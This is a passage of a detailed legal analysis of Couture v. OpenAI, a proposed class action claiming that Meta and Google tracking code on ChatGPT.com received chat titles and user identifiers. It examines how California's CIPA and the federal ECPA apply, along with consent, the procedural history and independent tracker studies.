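# Wiretap claims in Couture v. OpenAI: how California and federal law apply to trackers on ChatGPT.com

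## The lawsuit and the two wiretap statutes

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a proposed class action about trackers on ChatGPT.com, the website for OpenAI's chatbot. Amargo Couture, a San Diego resident, filed it on May 13, 2026 in the federal district court for the Southern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-03000). Judge Marilyn Huff presides. Couture alleges that OpenAI put tracking code from Meta and Google on the site, which runs in a visitor's browser and sends data to those companies. She says the code sent them the topics of users' chats and the users' identities. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, and Couture has not yet proved any of her factual claims.

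Couture's main claims depend on two wiretap statutes, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA) and the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), rather than on any law about artificial intelligence. Both statutes make eavesdropping a crime and let the person overheard sue. Much of the dispute is about whether these statutes, which grew out of worries about phone taps and hidden microphones, apply to common web advertising tools.

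### The parties, the counts and the classes

OpenAI Global, LLC is the only defendant. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by Couture's lawyers at Bursor & Fisher, describes it as a Delaware company with its main office in San Francisco that owns and operates ChatGPT.com. Meta and Google, the alleged recipients of the data, are not defendants, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). Couture argues under California's wiretapping provision that OpenAI helped Meta and Google eavesdrop, so she has to prove wrongdoing by two companies that are not in the case to defend themselves.

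Couture says that she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026 and typed in queries about her health, her finances and other private matters. Her original complaint did not quote any of these queries. She also says that she has had active Facebook and Google accounts for years and uses them in the same browser as ChatGPT. Under her theory, the login cookies for those accounts tie a chat topic to a named person.

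She brought four counts:

1. Violation of ECPA. Couture alleges that OpenAI intercepted users' electronic communications, or procured Meta and Google to do so, and then disclosed and used what the interception yielded.
2. Violation of Section 631 of CIPA, the provision against wiretapping and against reading messages in transit. Here she accuses OpenAI of aiding Meta and Google.
3. Violation of Section 632 of CIPA, which forbids using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication.
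4. Invasion of privacy under the California Constitution, together with "intrusion upon seclusion", a California claim for highly offensive privacy violations, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* (2026) explains.

She wants damages for each violation and a court order against the practice.

A class action lets one person sue for many others in the same position, if the judge agrees to certify the class. Bursor & Fisher proposed a class of all persons whose identifying information and ChatGPT communications went to third parties through their use of the website, and a smaller subclass of California residents who used the site while in California. The complaint's opening paragraph refers to United States residents, but the formal definition of the larger class has no such limit. The lawyers estimated that the larger class has millions of members, and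 they gave no start or end date for the "class period" in either definition.

Couture brings the ECPA count for the whole class and the two CIPA counts for the California subclass alone. She also brings the fourth count for the whole class, although it rests wholly on California law. A user in Ohio would therefore need to explain why California's constitution protects a chat typed in Ohio. The obvious argument is that OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

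The case is in federal court under the rules for large class actions, which require more than $5 million in dispute and at least one class member from a different state than the defendant. It is in San Diego because Couture lives there.

Some of the complaint's wording looks borrowed from lawsuits over trackers on medical websites. The Section 632 count mentions California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, a statute that Couture does not sue under. The privacy count refers to "patients' private communications", and elsewhere the complaint describes data going to "dozens of parties" but names two. These problems don't defeat any of the claims, but they suggest that the case relies heavily on earlier litigation about hospitals and pharmacies, where the sensitive subject was often plain from the website itself. ChatGPT users write about anything, and Couture's own example of a query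 is about who won the Super Bowl.

### What the statutes were written to stop

The California Legislature wrote in the first section of CIPA that advances in science and technology had produced "new devices and techniques for the purpose of eavesdropping upon private communications", and that it wanted to protect Californians' privacy against them. In 1967, those devices were wiretaps, bugs and recorders small enough to hide.

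Section 631 prohibits tapping a telegraph or telephone line. It also prohibits reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, while the message is in transit and without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Using information obtained in either way, or helping someone else do any of these things, is also an offense. Section 632 covers the use of a device to overhear or record a confidential conversation, whether or not anyone taps a wire. Violating either section is a crime. Section 637.2 also allows private lawsuits over violations, and the plaintiff need not have suffered actual damages.

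Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968, a year after California passed its statute. The federal act protected "wire" and "oral" communications, which in practice meant the human voice, on the telephone or in a room. By the mid-1980s people were sending text and data between computers, which the act did not obviously cover. In 1986, ECPA added a third category, "electronic communication", defined broadly to include transfers of signs, signals, writing and data by wire, radio and similar systems that affect interstate commerce. To "intercept" such a communication is to acquire its contents with a device. People may sue when someone unlawfully intercepts, discloses or uses their communications.

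The text of the federal statute has covered computer traffic since before the web existed. Section 631 still refers to telegraph and telephone wires, so courts had to decide whether it applied to anything else.

Both sides can find support in the statute's wording. The ban on tapping applies to a "telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable, or instrument", which is hard to apply to a web browser. The ban on reading messages in transit is broader, covering "any message, report, or communication" passing over "any wire, line, or cable". It doesn't mention telephones, and a query typed into a website travels over wires and cables. Plaintiffs in tracking cases therefore rely mostly on the second ban. They also argue that a legislature worried about new devices is unlikely to have wanted to limit its law to the devices of 1967.

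There is a respectable argument that the 1967 Legislature did not outlaw this kind of tracking when it passed CIPA, even if the tracking is bad. CIPA is a criminal statute, and courts ordinarily resolve real doubt about the reach of a criminal law in favor of the accused. If loading an analytics script counts as aiding a wiretap, many ordinary businesses have unknowingly committed crimes.

Federal judges in California have nonetheless mostly accepted the broader reading. Bursor & Fisher cite two district court rulings. *Bradley v. Google* (2006) applied CIPA to electronic communications, and *Matera v. Google* (2016) held that the act covers new technologies and that courts should read it broadly to protect privacy. They also cite *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived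 CIPA and other privacy claims over Facebook's collection of people's browsing histories. This ruling carries the most weight of the three because it comes from an appeals court, but it decided only that the claims could go forward, not that Facebook had broken the law.

As Couture describes it, the tracking on ChatGPT closely resembles Facebook's collection of browsing data. A phone tap gives an outsider a copy of a call while the two callers are still talking. Couture alleges that the tracking code makes the user's browser send Meta and Google a separate message while the user is communicating with OpenAI, and that this message includes the topic of the chat.

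Lawyers have used the same theory to sue many kinds of business. PPC Land mentions a March 2026 suit against the hardware chain Ace Hardware over trackers that allegedly kept running after visitors had rejected them. The theory also won at trial in August 2025, when a federal jury found that Meta had violated CIPA by collecting sensitive health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app, without their consent. That verdict shows that a 1967 eavesdropping law can create liability for software embedded in another company's product, but it does not settle whether a short description of a chat is similar enough to the health data in Flo to create the same liability.

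### One party's consent or everyone's

The two statutes differ on whose consent makes listening lawful. Suppose that Ann telephones Ben, and Ben lets Carol listen on an extension without telling Ann. Carol is generally not liable under federal law, because one participant's consent is enough. She can be liable under California law, which requires Ann's consent as well.

Before 1967, California law allowed people to record a telephone call with one participant's consent. CIPA replaced that rule with a requirement that all participants consent, as the California Supreme Court recounted in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002). The court had considered a case much like Ann's in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), where a woman asked a lawyer to listen on an extension while she spoke with her husband. It held that Section 631 applied to the lawyer. The rule reflects the idea that telling something to one person,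 who may later repeat it, differs from having an unannounced second listener hear it firsthand.

In this case, the ChatGPT user is in Ann's position, OpenAI is in Ben's, and Meta and Google are in Carol's. OpenAI installed the tracking code, so if the code did pass on the contents of chats, OpenAI presumably agreed to it. Under ECPA, that consent would normally defeat Couture's federal claim. Her claim therefore probably depends on the crime-tort exception, which removes the protection of one-party consent when the purpose of the interception was to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). She alleges that the purpose here was to violate CIPA and invade users' privacy.

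Under CIPA, Couture does not need the federal crime-tort exception, because OpenAI's consent alone cannot excuse Meta and Google. The user must also have consented. OpenAI maintains that Couture did so by accepting its terms and privacy policy.

The federal count could cover users across the country, but it has to overcome a rule that favors any website operator that chose its own trackers. The California counts cover only the state's residents, but they matter more to the case because they avoid that rule.

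### What a motion to dismiss decides

OpenAI has moved to dismiss both versions of Couture's complaint, asking the court to end the case early on the ground that the allegations, even if true, state no valid claim. To decide such a motion, the judge assumes that the tracking code did what Couture describes, draws reasonable inferences in Couture's favor, and asks whether that conduct would violate each law Couture invokes. She does not hear witnesses or weigh competing evidence at this stage.

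The assumption does not cover bare legal conclusions, which the Supreme Court told judges to disregard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The Court also required plaintiffs to plead facts that make a claim plausible. A description of which data left the browser, when, and for which company's servers therefore supports Couture's claims much more than a statement that OpenAI "intercepted" communications, which adds little by itself.

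Courts often let plaintiffs amend a complaint that has been dismissed. In a suit over Gemini, Google's AI assistant, the plaintiffs accused Google of using Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls. A California federal judge dismissed the case because they had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that the judge gave them permission to amend. The case is only partly comparable to Couture's because it involved Google's own assistant and no outside company's trackers, but she must also be specific in her claims.

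If Huff denies the motion, Couture would win only the right to continue, and OpenAI could still contest every fact. The parties would move to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Couture's lawyers could ask how OpenAI had configured the trackers and what the trackers sent. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling of this kind in another AI case, *Bouck*, where the judge assumed the allegations were true in letting the claims proceed and made no factual findings on the merits.

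Consent is a defense, and courts often need evidence before they can rule on a defense. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss may consider documents the complaint relies on, and some public documents whose authenticity nobody disputes. OpenAI's posted terms may qualify, which would give the company a chance to win on consent before discovery starts.

Huff must follow the Ninth Circuit and, on the meaning of CIPA, the California Supreme Court. Most decisions about tracking code come from individual district judges ruling on motions like this one, and those decisions don't bind her. If neither higher court has decided a question about CIPA, she has to predict how the California Supreme Court would decide it, and district judges can reasonably make different predictions about the same words.

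### The case so far

Another user brought a similar suit against a chatbot operator before Couture did. On March 31, 2026, David Noel sued Perplexity AI, which runs an AI search engine, along with Meta and Google, in the Northern District of California. He filed as John Doe but continued under his own name after Judge Vince Chhabria refused to let him stay anonymous. Noel alleged that trackers had sent Meta and Google complete and partial transcripts of his conversations, a larger disclosure than the chat topics at issue in Couture's case. He withdrew the suit on May 1, before any defendant had answered the complaint, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026). He withdrew it "without prejudice", so he may file it again.

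Four days later, on May 5, a California resident named Saje Lim sued OpenAI in the same district. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called the case one of the first in federal court over the disclosure of what people type into AI chatbots. Apart from the plaintiff, *Lim v. OpenAI Global LLC*, number 3:26-cv-04063, was nearly identical to Couture's case. Top Class Actions (2026), a legal news site, lists the same three lawyers from Bursor & Fisher, the same statutes, and the same two groups of plaintiffs, a nationwide class and a California subclass. Sentences it quotes from Lim's complaint reappear in Couture's.

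Lim dropped her case without prejudice on May 13, the day the same firm filed Couture's in San Diego. That date comes from *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* (p4sc4l, 2026), a newsletter post that cites the court docket but credits most of its text to ChatGPT. The date therefore deserves some caution, though it fits the other facts. If the date is right, the lawyers changed the plaintiff and the court but kept the same legal theory.

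OpenAI filed its first motion to dismiss in mid-July. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026), from July 18, describes the motion as based on consent, and Marketing Edge's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of privacy suit as trust battle intensifies* (2026) gives October 5 as the hearing date. Couture amended her complaint before Huff ruled. Because an amended complaint replaces the original, the July motion became moot and the hearing unnecessary.

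The amended complaint uses OpenAI's own publicity as evidence against the company. Couture cites a January report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and says 40 million people a day consult it, and a June report that says 200 million people a month ask it about money. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) describes these additions and her allegation that OpenAI encourages users to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. The additions seem designed to show that users had good reason to think their chats were private, which is relevant to Section 632 and the privacy count. They add little about what the trackers sent.

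OpenAI moved to dismiss again on Wednesday, August 19. It repeated the consent defense and applied it to all of Couture's claims, according to a passage from the motion in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) reports that the company also accused her of portraying ubiquitous analytics and marketing technology as eavesdropping tools. Huff tentatively set a hearing for November 2.

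OpenAI also faces a later proposed class action from two ChatGPT users who object that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. That suit does not involve Meta's or Google's tracking code.

Searches up to December 6, 2026 found no ruling on OpenAI's second motion and no report of the November hearing. The latest coverage found dates from August, so the court may have issued an order that the press did not report. Noel and Lim both withdrew before a judge had considered whether their claims were sound. For now, the closest guidance on Couture's claims comes from cases about trackers on other kinds of websites and apps.

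## What the tracking code on ChatGPT.com is said to send

All four of Couture's counts depend on the allegation that Meta and Google received chat topics and users' identities. Her lawyers support this with a worked example and recordings of network traffic from April 2026. Three research groups also tested ChatGPT's website that spring. Their results support parts of her account but differ on which data each company received.

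### How the second message leaves the browser

When someone visits a website, their browser sends a request to the site's server, which returns a page that includes code for the browser to run. If the site's operator has added tracking code, the browser also loads a script from the tracking company. That script reads some facts about the page and makes the browser send them directly to the tracking company in a second message, which the visitor doesn't see.

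Bursor & Fisher allege this sequence for both Meta and Google, in nearly identical words. They say the second message contains the original request for the page and whatever else the script collects. They call this duplicating the communication, which is a little misleading. By their own account, the user's browser creates a new message containing what the script found on the page and sends it to Meta or Google. Nobody copies data in transit between the user and OpenAI.

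Companies install the Meta Pixel, a script the complaint calls by its older name, the Facebook Pixel, to measure their advertising and to have Meta show their ads to people who have visited their sites or who resemble those visitors. By default, the script reports a page's address and metadata, such as its title. The site's operator can also set it to report particular actions, such as purchases, by choosing from Meta's list or defining new ones.

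Google Analytics gives website operators reports on how people find and use their sites, and it can pass data to Google's advertising products. An optional feature, Google signals, links the data to the accounts of visitors who are signed in to Google.

### The Super Bowl example

In the complaint's example, a user types "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" into ChatGPT. The conversation gets the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", which appears in the browser tab. The Meta Pixel reads the title, and the browser sends it to a facebook.com address in a field called "pmd[title]". The same message includes Facebook's cookies. Google's code sends the same title in a field called "dt", for document title.

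PPC Land reports that the recordings date from April 28, 2026, about two weeks before Couture sued. One message to Google was sent at 6:17:19 p.m. Eastern time and the message to Meta at 6:18:03. The message to Google went to an address for Google Ads, which advertisers use to learn whether an ad led to a sign-up or a sale. The complaint, however, attributes Google's collection to Google Analytics. A second PPC Land article, *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*, reports that Google also received the conversation's web address and a session ID.

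Bursor & Fisher describe the message to Meta as "simultaneous" with the user's question. That can't be exactly right if the message contains a title that ChatGPT wrote in response to the question. OpenAI's system has to receive the question before it can write a title, and the title has to reach the browser before a script can read it there. The gap may be only a second or two, but it matters to whether anyone read the question in transit. The two timestamps can't be used to measure the gap, because neither shows when the user submitted the question.

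The lawyers also write that the question itself "becomes the header value" of the tab, but in their own example the title is a summary that corrects the spelling of "Superbowl" and isn't phrased as a question. With a prompt this short, the summary omits almost nothing. A four-word title for a long message about an illness would omit most of the message, but it could still name the illness.

In comments quoted by PPC Land, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said ChatGPT probably uses a separate request to a language model to summarize the opening prompt, and wondered whether OpenAI instructs that model to keep health information and other sensitive details out of titles. The complaint does not address this, and its only example of a title is about football.

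### The identifiers

Couture alleges that five kinds of identifier linked chat titles to particular browsers or people. Most are cookies, which are small text files that a website stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with later requests.

| Identifier | Recipient | What it contains, according to the complaint | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_user cookie | Meta | The user's Facebook ID, unencrypted | 90 days if the user chose to stay logged in, otherwise until the browser closes |
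| fr cookie | Meta | An encrypted Facebook ID and a browser identifier | 90 days, renewed by logging in to Facebook |
| _fbp cookie | Meta | An identifier for the browser | 90 days, renewed by returning to the same site |
| "em" field | Google | A hashed email address | Not a cookie; sent when a user logs in or creates an account |
| Secure-3PSID cookie | Google | The user's Google profile ID | Not given |

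Of these, the c_user cookie identifies a person most directly. It contains the permanent number that Facebook gives each account, and Bursor & Fisher say that anyone with that number can find the person's profile and name.

When a person logs in to Facebook, Facebook stores a number identifying them in the browser's c_user cookie, and the browser attaches that cookie to later messages to facebook.com. OpenAI's page cannot read the cookie, and Meta issued the number itself, so the complaint describes this loosely when it accuses OpenAI of disclosing these numbers to Meta. But Meta does learn from the message that the person with this number has a chat called "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", so the correction does not defeat the privacy complaint.

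How many cookies Meta receives depends on whether the user has a Facebook account and is logged in. A logged-in user's browser sends both c_user and fr. If the user has recently logged out, the browser sends fewer cookies but still includes fr. If the user never had an account, it sends fewer still, and the _fbp cookie can distinguish the browser but doesn't contain a name.

Couture alleges that she is routinely logged in to Google in the browser she uses for ChatGPT, but says only that she "routinely accesses" Facebook in that browser. PPC Land reported that she stayed logged in to both, which goes slightly beyond the complaint. The difference is probably small, because login cookies can last a long time.

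The allegations about Google have a larger gap. In a heading, the complaint accuses OpenAI of sending Google "User IDs". It earlier defines a User-ID in Google Analytics as a string of up to 256 characters that a site's operator assigns to each account. The paragraphs about ChatGPT never describe such a string. They mention the Google profile ID in the Secure-3PSID cookie, and the heading may refer only to that.

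### Why a hashed email needs no decryption

A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 letters and digits. The same email address always gives the same result, and there is no practical way to run the calculation backward.

Google would not need to reverse the hash to identify the user. Suppose she logs in to ChatGPT with an address that she also uses for her Google account, and the code sends Google the hash of that address. Google applies the same function to the addresses it already has on file. If one result matches, Google knows whose address it received. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company receiving the same hash from two websites can also tell that the same person used both.

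The complaint wrongly says that Google can "decrypt" the hashed addresses because it is "the entity that creates the hash." Decryption uses a key to reverse encryption, and a hash has no key. It also doesn't matter who created the hash, because anyone who runs the same function on the same address gets the same result.

The mistake does little harm to Couture's case. Her lawyers quote the Federal Trade Commission's warning that hashes "can still be used to identify users", which is correct and is all they need. Unlike decryption, though, matching works only for addresses that the recipient already has or can guess. Google knows every Gmail address. If a user had given a non-Gmail address only to OpenAI, its hash would give Google a lasting identifier for that user but not a name.

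### Topics, not whole prompts

Several accounts of the litigation describe the code as sending more data than Couture's lawyers have documented. Bloomberg Law, writing about the earlier Lim suit, reported that the code transmitted "users' queries". The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* described Couture's suit in similar words. Bateman (2026), in *OpenAI targeted in CIPA lawsuit over sharing sensitive ChatGPT queries with advertisers*, wrote that the duplicate data included "the query itself".

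The complaint's example shows only a title going to Meta and Google, and its headings refer to "query topics". But a reader could easily think it alleges that OpenAI sends Meta the full text of queries, because it says that when users enter queries, OpenAI "discloses that information to Meta in real time". The complaint does not allege that ChatGPT's answers went to either company.

### What independent tests found

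Researchers can check such allegations by opening an account on a chatbot's website, typing a known prompt and recording everything the browser sends. They then search the recording for the prompt, the title and the account's email address. Their results for ChatGPT differ from one another and from what the complaint alleges.

| Source | Date | What outside companies received from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
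| Complaint's recordings | April 28, 2026 | Meta: title and Facebook cookies. Google: title, hashed email and Google cookies |
| Jazlan and colleagues | April 2026 | A chat identifier, but no words from the prompt |
| LeakyLM | Published May 6, 2026 | Google: title and conversation address. Meta: nothing observed |
| Bekos and colleagues | May 6 to 20, 2026 | Meta: title. Google: email address |

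Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". They used new accounts in Chrome, which, unlike Safari and Firefox, did not block trackers by default. Seventeen chatbots shared some information with an outside company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both prompts and answers to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a visitor's screen. The researchers found that ChatGPT exposed an identifier for the chat, which can show that two messages belong to the same conversation but not what it is about.

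The test behind that finding may have ended too early to catch a title, which would weaken it as evidence against Couture. The Davis researchers sent one prompt and stopped recording once the chatbot had answered. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, argue that such a short session misses titles that appear after the first prompt. Their group at Stony Brook University examined when nine other chatbot sites leaked titles or prompts. All nine leaked the title when a user returned to an existing conversation, but only six leaked a title or prompt when the user first submitted a prompt. If ChatGPT behaved like the other three, the Davis test would have missed the leak. The Stony Brook group could not check, because OpenAI had removed the trackers before that part of the study began.

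The group's main test covered 42 chatbots. The researchers wrote to the general-purpose ones about the weather and about finding a dentist, switched back and forth between the two chats, and accepted any cookies offered. Half of the chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word. You.com, which put the prompt into the page's web address, sent Google an average of 92 messages containing it for each prompt submitted. ChatGPT leaked titles but not full prompts. This finding is the best independent support for Couture's basic allegation, and it suggests the broader press accounts were wrong.

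Bekos and colleagues support only part of the complaint. In their test, Meta received the title and Google received the email address, but neither company received both. Couture alleges that each company could connect the title to a person by itself, Google through the hashed email and Meta through the Facebook ID. The researchers started each session in a clean browser with no stored cookies, so the Pixel had no Facebook ID to send. Their results can't confirm or refute the allegation about the c_user cookie, which for now rests on the complaint's own recording.

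They also found that ChatGPT leaked far more often when they registered with a Gmail address than with one on their own mail server. They ran only one session with each account, so the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers who accepted the paper raised the small number of sessions as a concern.

The third test comes from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, whose report LeakyLM covers ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The institute announced it in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), one day after Lim sued. Its researchers varied whether the user was logged in, had paid and had accepted cookies. They found that ChatGPT sent Google Analytics the chat title and the conversation's address only for logged-in users of the free version, even if those users refused cookies.

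The researchers did not see the Meta Pixel active on ChatGPT. The site's security settings allowed browsers to contact Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and other advertising companies, but the researchers observed no messages to them. They suggested that OpenAI might activate these trackers only for certain account types, countries or test groups. This could explain why a lawyer in the United States and a researcher elsewhere would record different results on the same website in the same month, but nobody has shown that it does.

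IMDEA's strongest warning was about conversation addresses. Many Grok chats were open to anyone with the address, so sending it to a tracker could expose the whole conversation. On ChatGPT, only the owner could open a chat unless they had shared it. The researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. A blogger who writes as ndurner replied that the report's framing was more dramatic than its strongest evidence justified, which is a fair criticism with respect to ChatGPT. The finding about titles does not depend on anyone opening the address.

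The groups also differ on private chats. IMDEA told users that its warnings applied even to private chats. The Davis researchers tested private chats and found that none, on ChatGPT or any other service they tested, exposed the conversation or the user's identity to an outside company. If that held throughout the period the lawsuit covers, chats in ChatGPT's temporary mode may fall outside Couture's theory.

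### OpenAI's settings and public statements

Both scripts collected titles through ordinary functions. On the sites that Bekos and colleagues could examine closely, Google's code read the browser's standard record of the page title, and Meta's copied the title's text from the page. On a shop's website, that title might be "Men's Running Shoes". The researchers call the capture of chat titles inadvertent, which could help OpenAI on any claim that requires intent. However, the study is evidence only of how the scripts work and doesn't establish what anyone at OpenAI knew.

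Operators can prevent such leaks without giving up tracking tools. IMDEA found that Anthropic had configured the analytics system on Claude's website not to forward conversation titles. After the Stony Brook group reported a leak from TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, its operator fixed the leak by changing one tracker's configuration. Bursor & Fisher allege that OpenAI chose to install the Pixel, but don't say which options it selected, whether it had turned on Google signals, or whether anyone there had considered what the titles would contain.

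OpenAI discloses that it uses advertising cookies. A mid-November 2026 version of its *Cookie policy* listed Meta's _fbp and fr cookies and several of Google's for use on chatgpt.com, with the purpose "Marketing measurement". The marketing list did not include c_user or Secure-3PSID. The policy covers cookies that OpenAI may use, which vary by region and by the user's choices, so the list does not prove that Meta's code was still running in November. The list also gives no indication that a chat title might be sent with a cookie, which bears on whether users consented.

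According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Faces Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Data Sharing*, OpenAI has said publicly that it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising. If chat titles did reach the Meta Pixel, OpenAI could defend that statement by arguing that a title is not chat content. That argument would fit its likely position on the wiretap claims, though it would probably surprise many users.

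There is also little evidence of how long the tracking lasted. Couture says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, but the recordings in her complaint come from a single day, and all three studies date from 2026. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that OpenAI removed the trackers that had been collecting chat titles, but gave no date or reason. None of the tests shows when OpenAI first installed them or whether they were collecting titles in 2025. The studies did not cover ChatGPT's mobile app, and the complaint concerns only the website. Someone who used ChatGPT only through the app might therefore have no claim under Couture's theory, even if all her allegations about the website are true.

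## Section 631: who is the eavesdropper and who is the helper

Section 631(a) of the California Penal Code puts four offenses into one long sentence, which courts usually separate into numbered clauses:

1. Intentionally tapping, or making an unauthorized connection with, a telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable or instrument.
2. Willfully reading a message in transit, or trying to read it or learn its meaning, without the consent of everyone in the conversation.
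3. Using or passing on information obtained by tapping or reading.
4. Aiding, agreeing with, employing or conspiring with someone else to do any of these things.

A person can violate the tapping clause or the reading clause without violating any other. The clauses on use and helping apply only if someone tapped a line or read, or tried to read, a message.

Bursor & Fisher quote all four clauses but accuse OpenAI only of helping. They allege that it "aided, agreed with, and conspired with" Meta and Google to track and intercept users' communications. Couture must therefore prove that Meta or Google broke the statute and that OpenAI helped.

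### OpenAI's place in the conversation

California courts do not treat a participant in a conversation as an eavesdropper on it. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and later played the tape for others. A state appeals court held that he had not violated Section 631, because a caller always knows that the other person is listening. A ChatGPT user likewise knows that OpenAI receives what they type.

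That rule did not protect the lawyer in *Ribas v. Clark* who listened on a phone extension at the wife's request, because the husband didn't know the lawyer was listening. Under Couture's theory, OpenAI is like the wife, a participant who let an outsider listen, and the helping clause covers such participants.

Crowell & Moring's *Chatbot Lawsuits Push Calif. Courts To Rethink Wiretap Law* describes how Judge Dana Sabraw, who sits on the same San Diego court as Huff, considered both theories in *Garcia v. Build.com* (2023). Sabraw held that Build.com could not eavesdrop on its own chats with customers. The claim that it had helped someone else eavesdrop also failed, because the plaintiff had only speculated about which company supplied the chat software. Couture's complaint avoids that problem by naming Meta and Google and including recordings of data going to both.

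Judging by the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc.*, Couture would need more than this after discovery. Gutierrez sued the shoe company Converse over its website's chat feature, which the software company Salesforce helped to run. Her evidence was the encryption that Salesforce added to messages and a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The judges held that this showed at most that Salesforce could read her messages, not that it had read them or tried to. Since Gutierrez had not shown a violation by Salesforce, Converse could not be liable for aiding one.

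The decision is unpublished and so does not bind Huff, but it shows what Couture might eventually have to prove. She alleges that Meta and Google immediately viewed the data from ChatGPT, processed it and added it to datasets for targeting ads. Meta and Google would hold most of the evidence for that, and they are not defendants, so her lawyers would probably need subpoenas to get it.

OpenAI could also argue that Meta cannot eavesdrop on a message that the user's browser addressed to Meta. Facebook made this argument in the *Internet Tracking Litigation*, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it in a 2020 decision that, unlike *Gutierrez*, is binding. The court held that receiving a secret copy of a user's communication with a website does not make a company a party to that communication.

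### Whether the statute reaches the internet

The majority in *Gutierrez* found no evidence that Salesforce had made an unauthorized connection with a telephone line, and it did not decide whether the tapping clause covers online chat. Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately to say that it does not. He reasoned that a telephone in 1967 was a wired device that could only call other telephones, whereas a smartphone is a small computer. In his view, a message sent through a smartphone's browser does not travel over a "telephone wire" as lawmakers understood the term in 1967.

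Bybee also noted that the legislature amended CIPA in 1985, 1990 and 1992 to deal with cellular and cordless phones, and in 2017 added a provision that mentions websites and social media, but never updated Section 631(a) in the same way. He did not think judges should update it instead. He said the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 probably covers such complaints already, and suggested that plaintiffs may prefer CIPA because it offers $5,000 per violation instead of $750.

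The point about the 2018 act is the weakest part of his opinion. The right to sue that he cites concerns data exposed because a business failed to maintain reasonable security, which does not easily describe a tracker that a company installed on purpose.

Most judges agree with Bybee about the tapping clause, though, so it is unlikely to help Couture much. Bybee cited many district court rulings, including *Rodriguez v. Ford Motor Co.* (2024) from Huff's own district.

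Bybee's conclusion does not extend to the reading clause, the broader ban that plaintiffs in tracking cases mostly rely on. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called his opinion "particularly helpful" to defendants but also described it as limited to the tapping clause. In 2022, another Ninth Circuit panel wrote in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* that Section 631(a) "applies to Internet communications". That appeal concerned the reading clause, and the decision is also unpublished.

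OpenAI could still cite a footnote in which Bybee takes a press release by Jesse Unruh, then Speaker of the State Assembly, as a sign that all of Section 631(a) was about telephone conversations. If that is right, the reading clause would cover less than its words suggest. But Bybee treated the law's history as unnecessary where the text is clear, and "any message" is at least as clear as "telephone wire".

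Both sides can cite SB 690, a bill California lawmakers passed in 2026 to limit private lawsuits over website tracking. Law360's *Calif. Passes Bills To Limit Tracking Suits, Boost Privacy* reported that it had gone to the governor. The bill concerns a different part of CIPA, which covers pen registers, devices that record whom a person contacts but not what they say. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* warns companies that the bill is "not a complete solution". Plaintiffs can argue that lawmakers knew about tracking suits and chose to leave Section 631 available for them. Defendants can answer that inaction in 2026 is poor evidence of what a different legislature meant in 1967.

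### A tool or an outsider

Even if the reading clause covers web traffic, Meta and Google can violate it only if they are outsiders to the conversation. Most websites use other companies' software, and judges disagree about when the supplier of that software counts as part of the website.

The extension test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom used software from FullStory to record visitors' keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling so that Noom could replay their visits. A federal judge in Northern California compared FullStory's product to the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because FullStory captured and stored the data for its client and the plaintiffs had not alleged that it used the data itself. The judge therefore treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, which was a party to the conversation.

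Another judge in the same district rejected that approach in *Javier* in 2023, after the case had returned from the Ninth Circuit. The software again recorded visits to a website, but the judge asked whether its supplier was capable of using the recordings for some other purpose (the capability test). The judge objected to *Graham* because Section 631 already has a separate clause on using intercepted information, which would be largely redundant if people became eavesdroppers only when they used what they heard. The judge also objected that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the listener on the extension planned to do with the information.

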